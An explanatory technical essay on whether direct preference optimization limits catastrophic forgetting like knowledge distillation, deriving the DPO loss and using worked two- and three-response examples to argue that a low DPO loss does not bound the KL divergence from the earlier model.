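# Does Direct Preference Optimization Limit Forgetting in the Way Knowledge Distillation Does?

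## Why would preference training be compared with distillation?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen (better) response and a rejected (worse) response. Training raises the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to a frozen earlier copy of the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate model of human preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it.

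Knowledge distillation, which predates DPO, trains one network to match the output probabilities of another, usually so that a small network can do the work of a large one. Researchers in continual learning, who study models that must learn one thing after another, later used distillation to limit forgetting. Since DPO also compares the model being trained with an earlier version of itself, some of these researchers have proposed that it limits forgetting in much the same way.

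### Forgetting

A neural network stores all its abilities in one shared set of weights. Training it on something new changes those weights, and an ordinary training loss does nothing to stop the change from damaging its earlier abilities. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about eight billion parameters, to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the answers in a dataset. Before training, the model recognised 99.6% of queries unrelated to food as unrelated, but afterwards it recognised only 10.7%. Such a model answers the greeting "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. Across the three models they trained for this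 task, the average error on English meals fell by more than half, but the share of non-English queries answered in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%.

Ordinary post-training seems to cause less forgetting than training on one narrow task. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models from widely used training pipelines with their starting checkpoints. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than the continual-learning literature had led them to expect. They also caution that when a model answers wrongly after training, the knowledge may be harder to elicit but not necessarily lost. The nutrition model may be an example, since it forces every query into the format of its training data.

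The usual score for forgetting comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Suppose a model learns T tasks in order, and let R(j, i) be its accuracy on task i just after it has learned task j. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change on the earlier tasks between the moment the model learned each one and the end of the sequence:

BWT = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summed over i = 1, …, T − 1

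If a model scores 80% and 70% on its first two tasks just after learning them, and 60% and 65% after learning a third, the changes are −20 and −5 points, and BWT is their average, −12.5 points. Negative values mean forgetting. BWT can miss some forgetting because it uses average scores. If a model loses ten correct answers on a task and gains ten others, its score doesn't change. Harmon and colleagues therefore count the items that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right.

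### Distillation from an earlier self

The most direct way to prevent forgetting is to keep training on the old data, but a developer may no longer have it. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, developed a method for image classifiers that doesn't need the old data. They first run every image of the new task through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to the old labels. A photograph of a sparrow from the new dataset, for example, gets a probability for each of the old network's thousand object categories. They then train the network on a weighted sum of two losses. One penalises wrong labels on the new task, and the other penalises any departure from the recorded probabilities. In distillation terms, *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) calls the model from the previous task the teacher and the model in training the student.

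In one of Li and Hoiem's experiments, a network with 68.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, was trained to tell bird species apart. Plain fine-tuning lowered its ImageNet accuracy to 50.7%. With the distillation penalty, accuracy fell only to 60.6%, which prevented a little over half of the loss but lowered accuracy on the birds by 0.6 points. The penalty helped less when the new images looked nothing like the old ones. When another network learned handwritten digits, plain fine-tuning lowered its ImageNet accuracy by roughly ten points, and the penalty prevented fewer than three points of that loss. The method constrains the network only on the new task's images, and digits give little information about how it classifies photographs of dogs.

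### Two directions of KL divergence

The distance that this penalty controls is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To apply it to language models, one treats the model as a policy, that is, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Wolfe, in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, gives the standard calculation: the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Write π_old for the earlier model and π_new for the model after training. For two distributions P and Q,

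KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)]

where the sum runs over all responses y. This is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses drawn from P. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The order of the arguments matters. The forward KL, KL(π_old‖π_new), averages over the old model's responses, and the reverse KL, KL(π_new‖π_old), averages over the new model's. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The old model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and after training the new model gives them 0.98 and 0.02. Then

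forward KL = 0.8 log(0.8/0.98) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.02) ≈ 0.30 nats

reverse KL = 0.98 log(0.98/0.8) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.2) ≈ 0.15 nats

If the new model's probability of B falls to 0.0002, the forward KL rises to 1.20 nats and would keep rising without limit as B became rarer. The reverse KL reaches only 0.22 nats, close to its upper limit in this case. They differ because the forward KL weights the loss of B by the old model's probability of B, which is 0.2, while the reverse KL weights it by the new model's probability, which is now close to zero. If the new model instead starts giving a response that the old one almost never gave, the reverse KL is the one that can grow without limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common labels for this contrast, "mode-covering" for the forward direction and "mode-seeking" for the reverse.

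Li and Hoiem's penalty is a form of forward KL penalty. Their loss is the cross-entropy between the recorded and current probabilities, after a step that flattens both sets slightly so that small probabilities count for more. This cross-entropy equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the recorded probabilities. Since the recorded probabilities never change, lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

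SFT also minimises a forward KL. Wolfe shows in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that its loss equals, up to a constant, the forward KL from the distribution of the training answers to the model. But this loss does not involve the old model, and it pulls the model towards the dataset wherever the dataset lies. The answers in an SFT dataset are normally off-policy, meaning that they come from a source other than the model being trained, such as people or a stronger model. Reinforcement learning usually uses on-policy data, which are responses that the model being trained has just produced.

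### From a KL penalty to the DPO loss

RLHF has a KL penalty of its own, in the reverse direction. After fitting a reward model r(x, y), which scores response y to prompt x, it looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the average E runs over responses drawn from π. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, normally after SFT, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give reasons for the penalty that have little to do with memory. It keeps the model near the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from giving up all variety in favour of a few high-scoring answers.

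DPO comes out of this objective by algebra, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, sets out line by line. The first move is to find the best policy. Writing the KL as an average over π and dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

E[log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the reference model after each response's probability has been multiplied by exp(r/β). The multiplied values do not add up to one, so one divides them by their sum, Z(x). The quantity to minimise is then a true KL divergence minus log Z(x), and Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

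π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In the two-response example, suppose the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 1, the multiplied values are 0.8 and 0.544, Z is 1.344, and the best policy gives B a probability of 0.405. Reducing β to 0.1 weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, so the same reward raises B's probability to 0.9998.

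Next, one takes logarithms and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is called the implicit reward because we can compute it from the two models without a separate reward model. The second term is impractical to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

Preference data make it unnecessary to know Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice, assumes that a judge picks the chosen response y⁺ over the rejected response y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A reward advantage of 1 gives 73%. Only the difference in rewards counts, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. With the model in training, π_new, in the place of π*, what remains is βu, where

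u = log[π_new(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π_new(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]

The margin u measures how much the log-odds of chosen over rejected have grown relative to the reference model. In the example with β = 1, the log-odds of B over A went from −1.39 to −0.39, a margin of 1 nat. With β = 0.1 the margin is 10 nats for the same reward. DPO then trains the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over preference pairs of

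−log σ(βu) = log(1 + exp(−βu))

To compute this for a pair, the training program needs four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models. It needs no reward model and samples no new responses from the model during training.

At the first step the trained model and the reference model are the same, so both ratios equal 1, the margin u is 0, and the loss is log(1 + 1) = log 2, about 0.693, for any data and any β. The loss on a pair falls below log 2 when the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and rises above it when the chosen response becomes relatively less likely. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient on each pair combines a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response with one that lowers the likelihood of the rejected response. The gradient's weight, β σ(−βu), starts at β/2 and is largest for pairs that the implicit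 reward ranks incorrectly.

### Where the resemblance lies

Both methods keep a frozen earlier model in memory and use its probabilities in the loss. Each also has a coefficient that its users describe as limiting how far the new model moves from the earlier one. In *Learning without Forgetting*, it is the weight on the old outputs. In DPO, it is β, and Lambert tells students that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" in the DPO loss through the reference model. A reader who comes from continual learning could easily assume the two losses are related, even though distillation penalises the forward KL and DPO is derived from an objective with the reverse KL.

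In *φ-DPO*, Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026) call DPO "a generalized form of distillation" that is more robust to forgetting, and they state inequalities that relate the forward KL to the DPO loss. They train multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on a sequence of tasks. At each step, the reference model π_ref is the model from the previous step, π_old. The chosen response is the dataset's own answer, and the rejected response is a plausible but flawed alternative written by a language model.

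That position contains three claims, which call for different kinds of evidence:

1. **A small DPO loss means a small KL divergence between the old and the new model.** This is a statement of mathematics, open to proof or to counterexample.
2. **DPO is a kind of distillation.** The answer depends on what one counts as distillation, and on what the DPO loss gives the model to match.
3. **DPO forgets less in practice.** Only experiments can decide this, by training models in different ways and measuring BWT or something like it.

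A good BWT score for DPO would not show that the KL divergence is bounded, because simpler changes, such as the lower learning rate Wolfe mentions, can also reduce forgetting.

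## Does a small DPO loss keep the new model close to the old one?

No. A model can drive its DPO loss almost to zero while its forward KL from the old model grows without limit, and an example with only two possible responses is enough to show it. The opposite view rests on two inequalities that Truong and colleagues state between the forward KL and the DPO loss:

Lemma 1: KL(π_old‖π_new) ≥ (log 2 − loss)² / C_lower

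Lemma 2: KL(π_old‖π_new) ≤ (16/α²) × loss

C_lower is a positive constant, and α is the share of candidate responses drawn from the old model when building the preference pairs. If the DPO loss bounded the forward KL from above, lowering the loss would help keep the new model close to the old one, as distillation does.

Both lemmas concern the ordinary DPO loss. Truong and colleagues also train with an SFT loss and give less weight to pairs the model already ranks confidently, so the lemmas would not describe their full method even if both were correct. For the same reason, their benchmark results don't depend on whether the lemmas are correct.

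### The lower bound

Lemma 1 gives a lower bound on the divergence between the new model and the old one, so it can't show that the two stay close. Truong and colleagues nevertheless interpret it as meaning that a small DPO loss keeps the new model near the old one. They repeat this reading in the slides for their conference talk, with the two arguments of the KL in the other order. The bound is zero when the loss equals log 2, which is the loss at the first step of training, and it rises as the loss falls, up to 0.48/C_lower at a loss of zero. So if Lemma 1 is true, a model with a small loss must have moved away from the old one.

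The proof, which Truong and colleagues give in their supplement, starts from a correct observation. The curve log(1 + exp(−βu)) lies above its tangent at u = 0, so

log(1 + exp(−βu)) ≥ log 2 − βu/2

Averaging over pairs and rearranging shows that the average margin is at least 2(log 2 − loss)/β. With β = 0.1, a loss of 0.5 requires an average margin of at least 3.9 nats, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 48. A loss of 0.1 requires at least 11.9 nats, a factor of roughly 140,000. Directly after this step, they remark that a small loss forces a large average margin, which is hard to reconcile with their interpretation of the lemma.

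The rest of the proof tries to turn a large margin into a large KL divergence, and this takes four assumptions.

The first is that the log-ratio log(π_new/π_old), which they treat as the reward, is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most some constant K for each unit of distance between two responses. The average margin is then at most K times the Wasserstein distance W₁(P⁺, P⁻), where P⁺ is the distribution of chosen responses and P⁻ is the distribution of rejected ones. W₁ is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Truong and colleagues concede that a language model may not be Lipschitz over all possible outputs, but argue that it is smooth enough around the likely ones. They don't specify how to measure the distance between two responses.

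I am less willing than they are to treat K as a constant. One example on their slides is a question about the area of some car parks in an aerial image, with "451m2" as the chosen answer and "450cm2" as the rejected one. To get a low loss on this pair, the model must give two very close responses very different log-ratios, so K must grow during training. C_lower contains K², so the lower bound weakens as the loss falls.

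Truong and colleagues' second assumption is that P⁺, the distribution of chosen responses, is no further from the new model than the old model is, and that P⁻, the distribution of rejected responses, is no further from the old model than the new model is. The triangle inequality then gives W₁(P⁺, P⁻) ≤ 3W₁(π_new, π_old). When training starts, the two models are identical and the right-hand side is zero, so the assumption would require P⁺ and P⁻ to be the same. They differ in this data, because the chosen responses are reference answers and the rejected ones are deliberate errors.

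This affects the conclusion as well as the proof. Suppose the old model gives response C with probability 0.998, and A and B with probability 0.001 each. The data contain only pairs in which A beats B. If training leaves C's probability unchanged and raises the log-odds of A over B by 20 nats, the loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.693 to 0.127, but the forward KL is only 0.019 nats because the old model rarely gave either response. If A and B had each started with probability 0.5, the same change would produce the same loss but a forward KL of 9.3 nats, 500 times as much. Lowering the loss below log 2 does require the model to change the probabilities of responses in the data, but the resulting KL depends on how often the old model gave those responses, so a constant independent of the data can't capture the relationship.

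The third assumption is Talagrand's transport inequality, which Truong and colleagues adopt "without a strict argument". It bounds the square of W₂, a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances, by a constant times the KL divergence:

W₂²(μ, π_old) ≤ 2C₀ KL(μ‖π_old) for every distribution μ

The inequality is false for a language model. If an old model gives two responses, one unit apart, with probability 0.5 each, and a small probability ε moves from one to the other, then W₂² equals ε, while the KL divergence is about 2ε². The inequality then holds only if C₀ is at least 1/(4ε), which is 250 for ε = 0.001 and 250,000 for ε = 0.000001, so no fixed C₀ works for all ε. The same problem arises for any finite set of responses, since there is a smallest distance between two of them. This is one of the less serious problems, because the proof uses only the weaker statement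 that W₁ is at most a constant times the square root of the KL, which is true when distances between responses have an upper limit.

At this point the argument has reached a floor for the reverse KL, since μ in Talagrand's inequality is the new model. To get to the forward KL, Truong and colleagues make their last assumption, that π_old(y|x)/π_new(y|x) lies between 1/M and M for every prompt and response. Under this condition the forward KL is at least 1/M³ times the reverse KL, and I can find no error in that step. The full constant is

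C_lower = 9M³β²K²C₀

But the bound M also limits how low the loss can go. If M = 10, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of ten. Each of the two log-ratios in the margin then lies between −2.3 and 2.3, so the margin can't exceed 4.6 nats, and with β = 0.1 the loss can't fall below log(1 + exp(−0.46)) = 0.489. To allow a loss of 0.1, M must be at least about 78,000. M³ is then around 5 × 10¹⁴, which makes the floor in Lemma 1 practically zero.

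Assuming the bound M also limits the forward KL, whatever the DPO loss. The forward KL is an average of log(π_old/π_new), so if no such value exceeds log M, neither does the average. For M = 10, the limit is about 2.3 nats. The assumption therefore already implies that the new model is close to the old one.

The statements of Lemmas 1 and 2 also contradict each other at low losses if the constants are fixed. As the loss approaches zero, the lower bound approaches 0.48/C_lower while the upper bound approaches zero. With C_lower = 1 and α = 1, for example, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound at every loss below 0.028. The contradiction could be avoided if M keeps the loss away from zero, but then the lemmas would not cover models with a very low loss. It could also be avoided if C_lower grows during training, but then the lower bound could fall as far as necessary, and the argument would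 depend entirely on the upper bound.

### The upper bound

Lemma 2 at least has the right form, because an upper bound on the forward KL that decreased with the loss would guard against forgetting and justify much of the comparison with distillation.

Its proof uses total variation (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no response. It also uses the excess loss, meaning the DPO loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor of the preferences could reach. Truong and colleagues link three inequalities:

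1. TV(π_old, π_new) ≤ TV(P⁺, P⁻)/α
2. TV(P⁺, P⁻) ≤ √(8 × excess loss)
3. KL(π_old‖π_new) ≤ 2 TV(π_old, π_new)²

Combining the three inequalities gives a bound of 16/α² times the excess loss, which is at most 16/α² times the loss. The algebra is correct, but none of the inequalities holds in general.

The proof of Inequality 1 assumes mixture sampling, in which a share α of the candidate responses comes from the old model and the rest from the new one. A judge whose choices follow the underlying reward then sorts the candidates into chosen and rejected. The proof uses the data-processing principle, by which passing two distributions through the same procedure can't make them easier to tell apart. That principle limits the difference between the outputs by the difference between the inputs, but the proof needs to limit the difference between the two models by the difference between chosen and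 rejected responses. No such limit exists. If the judge finds all responses equally good and tosses a coin, chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution and TV(P⁺, P⁻) is zero. Inequality 1 would then imply that the old and new models are identical, even if training had changed the new one.

Mixture sampling also doesn't match how they built their data, because neither the reference answers nor the errors were sampled from π_old or π_new. It is unclear what α should be for such data. If we set it to zero because nothing came from the old model, the ceiling 16/α² becomes infinite.

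Inequality 2 rests on the assumption of sign consistency. Let η be the true probability that a given response is a chosen one, and q the probability that the model predicts. (The DPO loss scores pairs, while η and q here refer to single responses, and the proof passes from one to the other without a derivation.) Sign consistency means that η and q fall on the same side of ½, so that the model and the judge favour the same response. From this Truong and colleagues derive

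|η − ½| ≤ |η − q| + |q − ½| ≤ 2|η − q|

The first of these steps is always true. The second requires q to be at least as close to ½ as it is to η, which sign consistency doesn't guarantee. When η = q = 0.9, for example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0. A model that predicts every preference perfectly has an excess loss of zero. Because of this mistake, inequality 2 would then imply that chosen and rejected responses have identical distributions, which would leave nothing to predict.

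The bound |η − ½| ≤ |η − q| does hold when η and q lie on opposite sides of ½, since the distance between them then includes the distance from η to ½. Sign consistency excludes this case. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the bound correctly to show what a small excess loss guarantees. They study "contextual preference accuracy", the share of comparisons in which the new model, relative to the reference model, has raised the odds of the response that the judge preferred. The model loses accuracy only when η and q lie on opposite sides of ½, and the loss is then |2η − 1|, which is at most 2|η − q|. Combining this with a standard bound on |η − q|, they prove that accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss).

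So an excess loss of 0.0067 guarantees an accuracy within 12 percentage points of the best attainable. This guarantee is useful, but accuracy measures only the direction in which the model has moved on each pair. A model that raised the odds of every preferred response by one per cent would have the same accuracy as one that raised them a billionfold. Wills and colleagues also caution that both responses in a pair can become less likely even when their ratio changes in the preferred direction.

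Inequality 3 is reversed. Pinsker's inequality is TV ≤ √(KL/2), and squaring it gives KL ≥ 2TV². The proof of Lemma 2 states Pinsker's inequality correctly but then writes the squared version with ≤ in place of ≥. The earlier example, in which two probabilities went from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.98 and 0.02, shows the error. The TV is 0.18 and twice its square is 0.065, but the forward KL is 0.30. When the new model's probability of the second response fell to 0.0002, the TV hardly changed, but the forward KL rose to 1.20. A limit on TV alone can't limit the forward KL, because TV depends only on how much probability has moved, while the forward KL also depends on how rare a once-common response has become.

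This last error would be fatal even if the other two inequalities were sound.

### Two responses

Lemma 2 could still be true even though its proof is faulty, so we test it directly. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, A and B, and the old model gives each a probability of 0.5. All candidates come from the old model, so α = 1. The judge always prefers A, and we keep the pairs that contain one A and one B. This setup satisfies the assumptions of Lemma 2 because the sampling is of the required kind, the judge follows a consistent ranking, and the new model favours A as soon as it has learned anything. We set β = 0.1, a common value and the one Truong and colleagues settle on.

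The old log-odds of A over B are zero, so the new log-odds equal the margin u. The new model therefore gives A a probability of σ(u) and B a probability of σ(−u). Every pair is the same, and

loss = log(1 + exp(−0.1u))

forward KL = ½ log[0.5/σ(u)] + ½ log[0.5/σ(−u)] = log cosh(u/2)

where cosh(z) = (exp(z) + exp(−z))/2. For large u the forward KL is very nearly u/2 − 0.69, so each further nat of margin adds half a nat. The ceiling in Lemma 2 is 16 times the loss. Anyone with a pocket calculator can reproduce the following values.

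| Margin u (nats) | New probability of B | DPO loss | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Ceiling claimed in Lemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.474 | 1.81 | 0.65 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.127 | 9.31 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.0067 | 24.3 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The forward KL passes the claimed ceiling at a margin of about 11 nats, and at a margin of 50 it is more than 200 times the ceiling. The lemma also fails if it is stated with the reverse KL, as in the slides. The reverse KL can't exceed log 2 in this example, but at a margin of 50 it is still more than six times the ceiling.

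A larger constant would make the ceiling fail at a larger u, but no constant would prevent the failure. As u grows, the loss shrinks exponentially while the forward KL grows in proportion to u. With α = 0.1, for example, the ceiling is 1,600 times the loss. At a margin of 50, that is 10.7 nats, less than half of the actual divergence.

No value of the average loss is evidence by itself that the new model has stayed close to the old one. This includes a value near log 2, although the table might suggest otherwise. Suppose the old model is evenly split between two responses on every prompt, and training moves the log-odds by 20 nats on each prompt, in the right direction on 72% of the prompts and in the wrong direction on the other 28%. The loss is 0.127 on the first group and 2.127 on the second, so the average is about 0.69, the same as before training. Yet the forward KL is 9.3 nats on every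 prompt.

The judge in the example always prefers the same response, a case other researchers had already identified as a weakness of DPO. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses of which one always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference with probability 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives the losing response a probability of exactly zero, regardless of the coefficient on the KL penalty (β, written τ in the paper), because no finite coefficient can offset an infinite difference in reward.

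This happens because the logistic loss never reaches a minimum, so a wider margin always lowers it a little further. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with losses that stop falling once the margin is wide enough. The squared loss (βu − 1)², for instance, is smallest at u = 1/β. In the two-response example, that is a margin of 10 nats and a forward KL of 4.3 nats, and a wider margin would raise the loss. If the squared loss were close to zero on every pair, we would know roughly how far the log-odds had moved, whereas a DPO loss close to zero shows only that they have moved a long way.

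Tang, Guo and colleagues think that DPO behaves reasonably well in practice because people's preferences are almost never deterministic. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reply, in effect, that DPO depends on the preferences recorded in the data, which can look deterministic even when people disagree. If people prefer A four times out of five, three independent judgements will all favour A with a probability of 51%. Most pairs of long responses occur only once in a dataset, and a single judgement always looks unanimous. Tang, Guo and colleagues' argument applies even less to the data of Truong and colleagues, where the reference answer wins every comparison by construction.

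### Where β and the preferences set the distance

There is a true upper bound in the neighbourhood of Lemma 2, and it comes straight from the derivation of DPO. Suppose that the preferences reflect a reward r whose highest and lowest values for a prompt differ by no more than R, and that training reaches the exact optimum, with the old model as the reference. The new model is then the best policy π* from that derivation, for which

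log[π_old(y|x)/π*(y|x)] = log Z(x) − r(x, y)/β

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the old model's responses, so log Z(x) lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest value of r/β. The right-hand side is a difference between two numbers in that range, and its size is at most R/β. The forward KL is an average of such terms, and the reverse KL is an average of the same terms with the sign changed. Therefore

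KL(π_old‖π*) ≤ R/β and KL(π*‖π_old) ≤ R/β

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, shows that the forward KL is at most R²/(8β²). This is tighter than the previous bound whenever R/β is below 8.

The loss doesn't appear in either bound, and it has little to do with the distance. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's in the two-response example, the judge prefers A 73% of the time. At the optimum βu = 1, so the model predicts the judge's choices with exactly the right probability. The remaining loss comes from the judge's inconsistency, and no model can remove it. It is 0.582 for any β, even though u = 1/β grows as β shrinks.

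| β | Margin at the optimum (nats) | Lowest possible loss | Forward KL (nats) | Limit R/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.582 | 49.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.582 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.582 | 0.12 | 1 |

Three models trained on the same preferences have the same DPO loss, but their distances from the old model differ by a factor of about 400. We therefore cannot tell from the loss alone how close a new model is to the old one.

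If we instead hold β at 0.1 and vary the preferences, fully trained models with smaller losses are further from the old model, whereas in distillation a smaller loss means the new model is closer. When the judge prefers A 55% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.688 and the forward KL at that optimum is 0.44 nats. At 73%, they are 0.582 and 4.3 nats, and at 99%, they are 0.056 and 22 nats. Clearer preferences are easier to predict, which lowers the loss, but fitting them requires a larger change in the model.

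The bound R/β requires a finite R, which rules out pairs on which judges always prefer the same response. Wills and colleagues exclude such pairs from their analysis of how well DPO can fit the data for the same reason. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also assumes that the implicit rewards are bounded when it extends its performance guarantees to DPO. A developer can't check R from the loss, and would need repeated judgements of the same pairs or some reason to think that the judges' preferences are never very lopsided.

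Preferences may also not come from any reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds between responses must add. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1 in each case, so A must beat C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. Real judges might prefer A to C only 73% of the time, and no assignment of rewards reproduces that, even though their ranking of the three is consistent. Wills and colleagues measure this misfit by summing the log-odds around every triangle of responses. They show that when preference and prediction probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1, the misfit leaves an excess loss that no increase in model size can remove. This makes the raw value of the loss harder to interpret, but it affects the bound on the distance less. Tang, Guo and colleagues prove that the exact minimum of the DPO loss is always the best KL-penalised policy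 for whichever reward fits the comparisons best, so one can apply the limit R/β to the range of that fitted reward, provided it is finite.

Reaching the exact optimum is the hardest of these conditions to meet. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the match between reward and optimal policy for "tabular" policies, which can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. A language model produces all its probabilities from one set of weights, so it may be unable to represent the policy the formula gives. Training also usually stops before it reaches any optimum.

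Stopping early can help keep the new model close to the old one. In the two-response example with a judge who always prefers A, the distance at the optimum is infinite, but the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and a run of fixed length ends at a finite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a practical remedy for this reason. *Generalized Preference Optimization* shows that the KL from the starting model depends on both β and the length of training. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models for 20,000 steps with different values of β, and measured this KL at intervals. With the DPO loss and β = 0.01, the models easily drifted to a large KL and their summaries got worse, while β = 100 held them so near the start that they could not reach the best performance. The KL ranges for neighbouring values of β overlapped, so either value could give the same KL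 with a different number of steps.

A developer therefore has to measure how far a DPO-trained model has moved from the old one. They can estimate the forward KL by sampling responses from the old model and comparing their log-probabilities under both models. The DPO loss covers only the responses in the preference pairs, but the bound R/β assumes that the model also assigns the right probabilities to every other response.

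## Does DPO's KL penalty survive training on fixed pairs?

DPO's KL penalty survives only in part. The penalty in RLHF covers every response that the new model produces, so any response that becomes much more likely than it was under the old model increases the penalty. The DPO loss covers only the responses in the dataset, and only through the margin between the two responses in each pair. If the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy for the KL-penalised objective also minimises the DPO loss. But other policies can minimise it too, and some of them are arbitrarily far from the old model.

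In their survey of preference training, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that DPO enforces its KL constraint "only at the optimal solution, not during optimization". This is a weaker guarantee than RLHF provides. When the pairs leave out some responses, even this guarantee fails, because the loss then has many optimal solutions.

### Responses outside the pairs

Suppose the old model gives three responses, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the preference pairs compare only A with B. After training, the new model gives A and B just under 0.5 each and C a probability of 0.000001. The odds of A over B were even before training and are even now, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693 for any β. The forward KL, however, is

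0.8 log(0.4/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.000001) ≈ 2.26 nats

Each further thousandfold drop in C's probability adds 1.4 nats to the KL divergence, without limit, while the DPO loss stays at 0.693. If C stands for an ability that the new data don't cover, the model has lost that ability without any increase in the DPO loss.

The reverse KL is only 0.22 nats here, but probability can also move from A and B to C. If the new model gives A and B 0.05 each and C 0.9, the loss is still 0.693, but the reverse KL is 1.15 nats. If C had started at 0.001, with A and B splitting the rest equally, the same new model would have a reverse KL of 5.9 nats.

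If judges split evenly between A and B, 0.693 is also the lowest possible loss. Every model that gives A and B equal probabilities then minimises the DPO loss, whatever probability it gives C. By contrast, only the old model maximises the RLHF objective when all three responses have equal rewards.

The example shows what the loss permits, but training may not lead there. A simple model might have a separate adjustable score for each response and convert the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. A DPO gradient step on a pair then raises the winner's score, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves C's alone. If the judges are evenly split, these steps cancel on average and the model stays where it started. If A always wins, C's probability changes only because the three probabilities must add up to one. When the margin between A and B reaches 20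 nats, C's probability has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.00002. This is the value it would have if C's reward lay halfway between those of A and B, although the data contain no information about C. In a real network, one set of weights produces all the scores, so training on other prompts also changes C's score, and the loss does not constrain the direction of that change.

### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about this gap in *The Importance of Online Data*. Their central concept is coverage, which is how fully the responses in the data span those the trained model might produce. If the data come from the reference model, as they assume, global coverage means that there is some constant C such that no policy under consideration gives any response more than C times its probability under the reference model. Local coverage requires this only of policies whose reverse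 KL from the reference model is below some limit. Global coverage is a severe condition. If training could put all the probability on a response that the reference model gives once in a billion samples, C would have to be at least a billion.

Song and colleagues generously assume that DPO's implicit reward matches the true reward with a small mean squared error over the reference model's responses, including the constant that pairwise comparisons can't determine. They prove that, without global coverage, a policy can satisfy this assumption and still have an infinite reverse KL.

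The proof also uses three responses. The reference model gives probability to the first two and none to the third. Suppose the learned policy underestimates the reward of each of the first two by 0.01. With β = 0.1, their probabilities are then exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, of what they should be. Because probabilities sum to 1, the third response gets the remaining 9.5%. The reference model never gives that response, so the reverse KL is infinite.

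A language model gives every string of tokens some positive probability, so the reverse KL can't be infinite, but it can still be large. If the reference model gave the third response a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which is ordinary for a specific hundred-token text, the same 9.5% would contribute about 10.7 nats to the reverse KL. The error on that response would be enormous, but it would hardly affect the mean squared error, which weights each response by its probability under the reference model.

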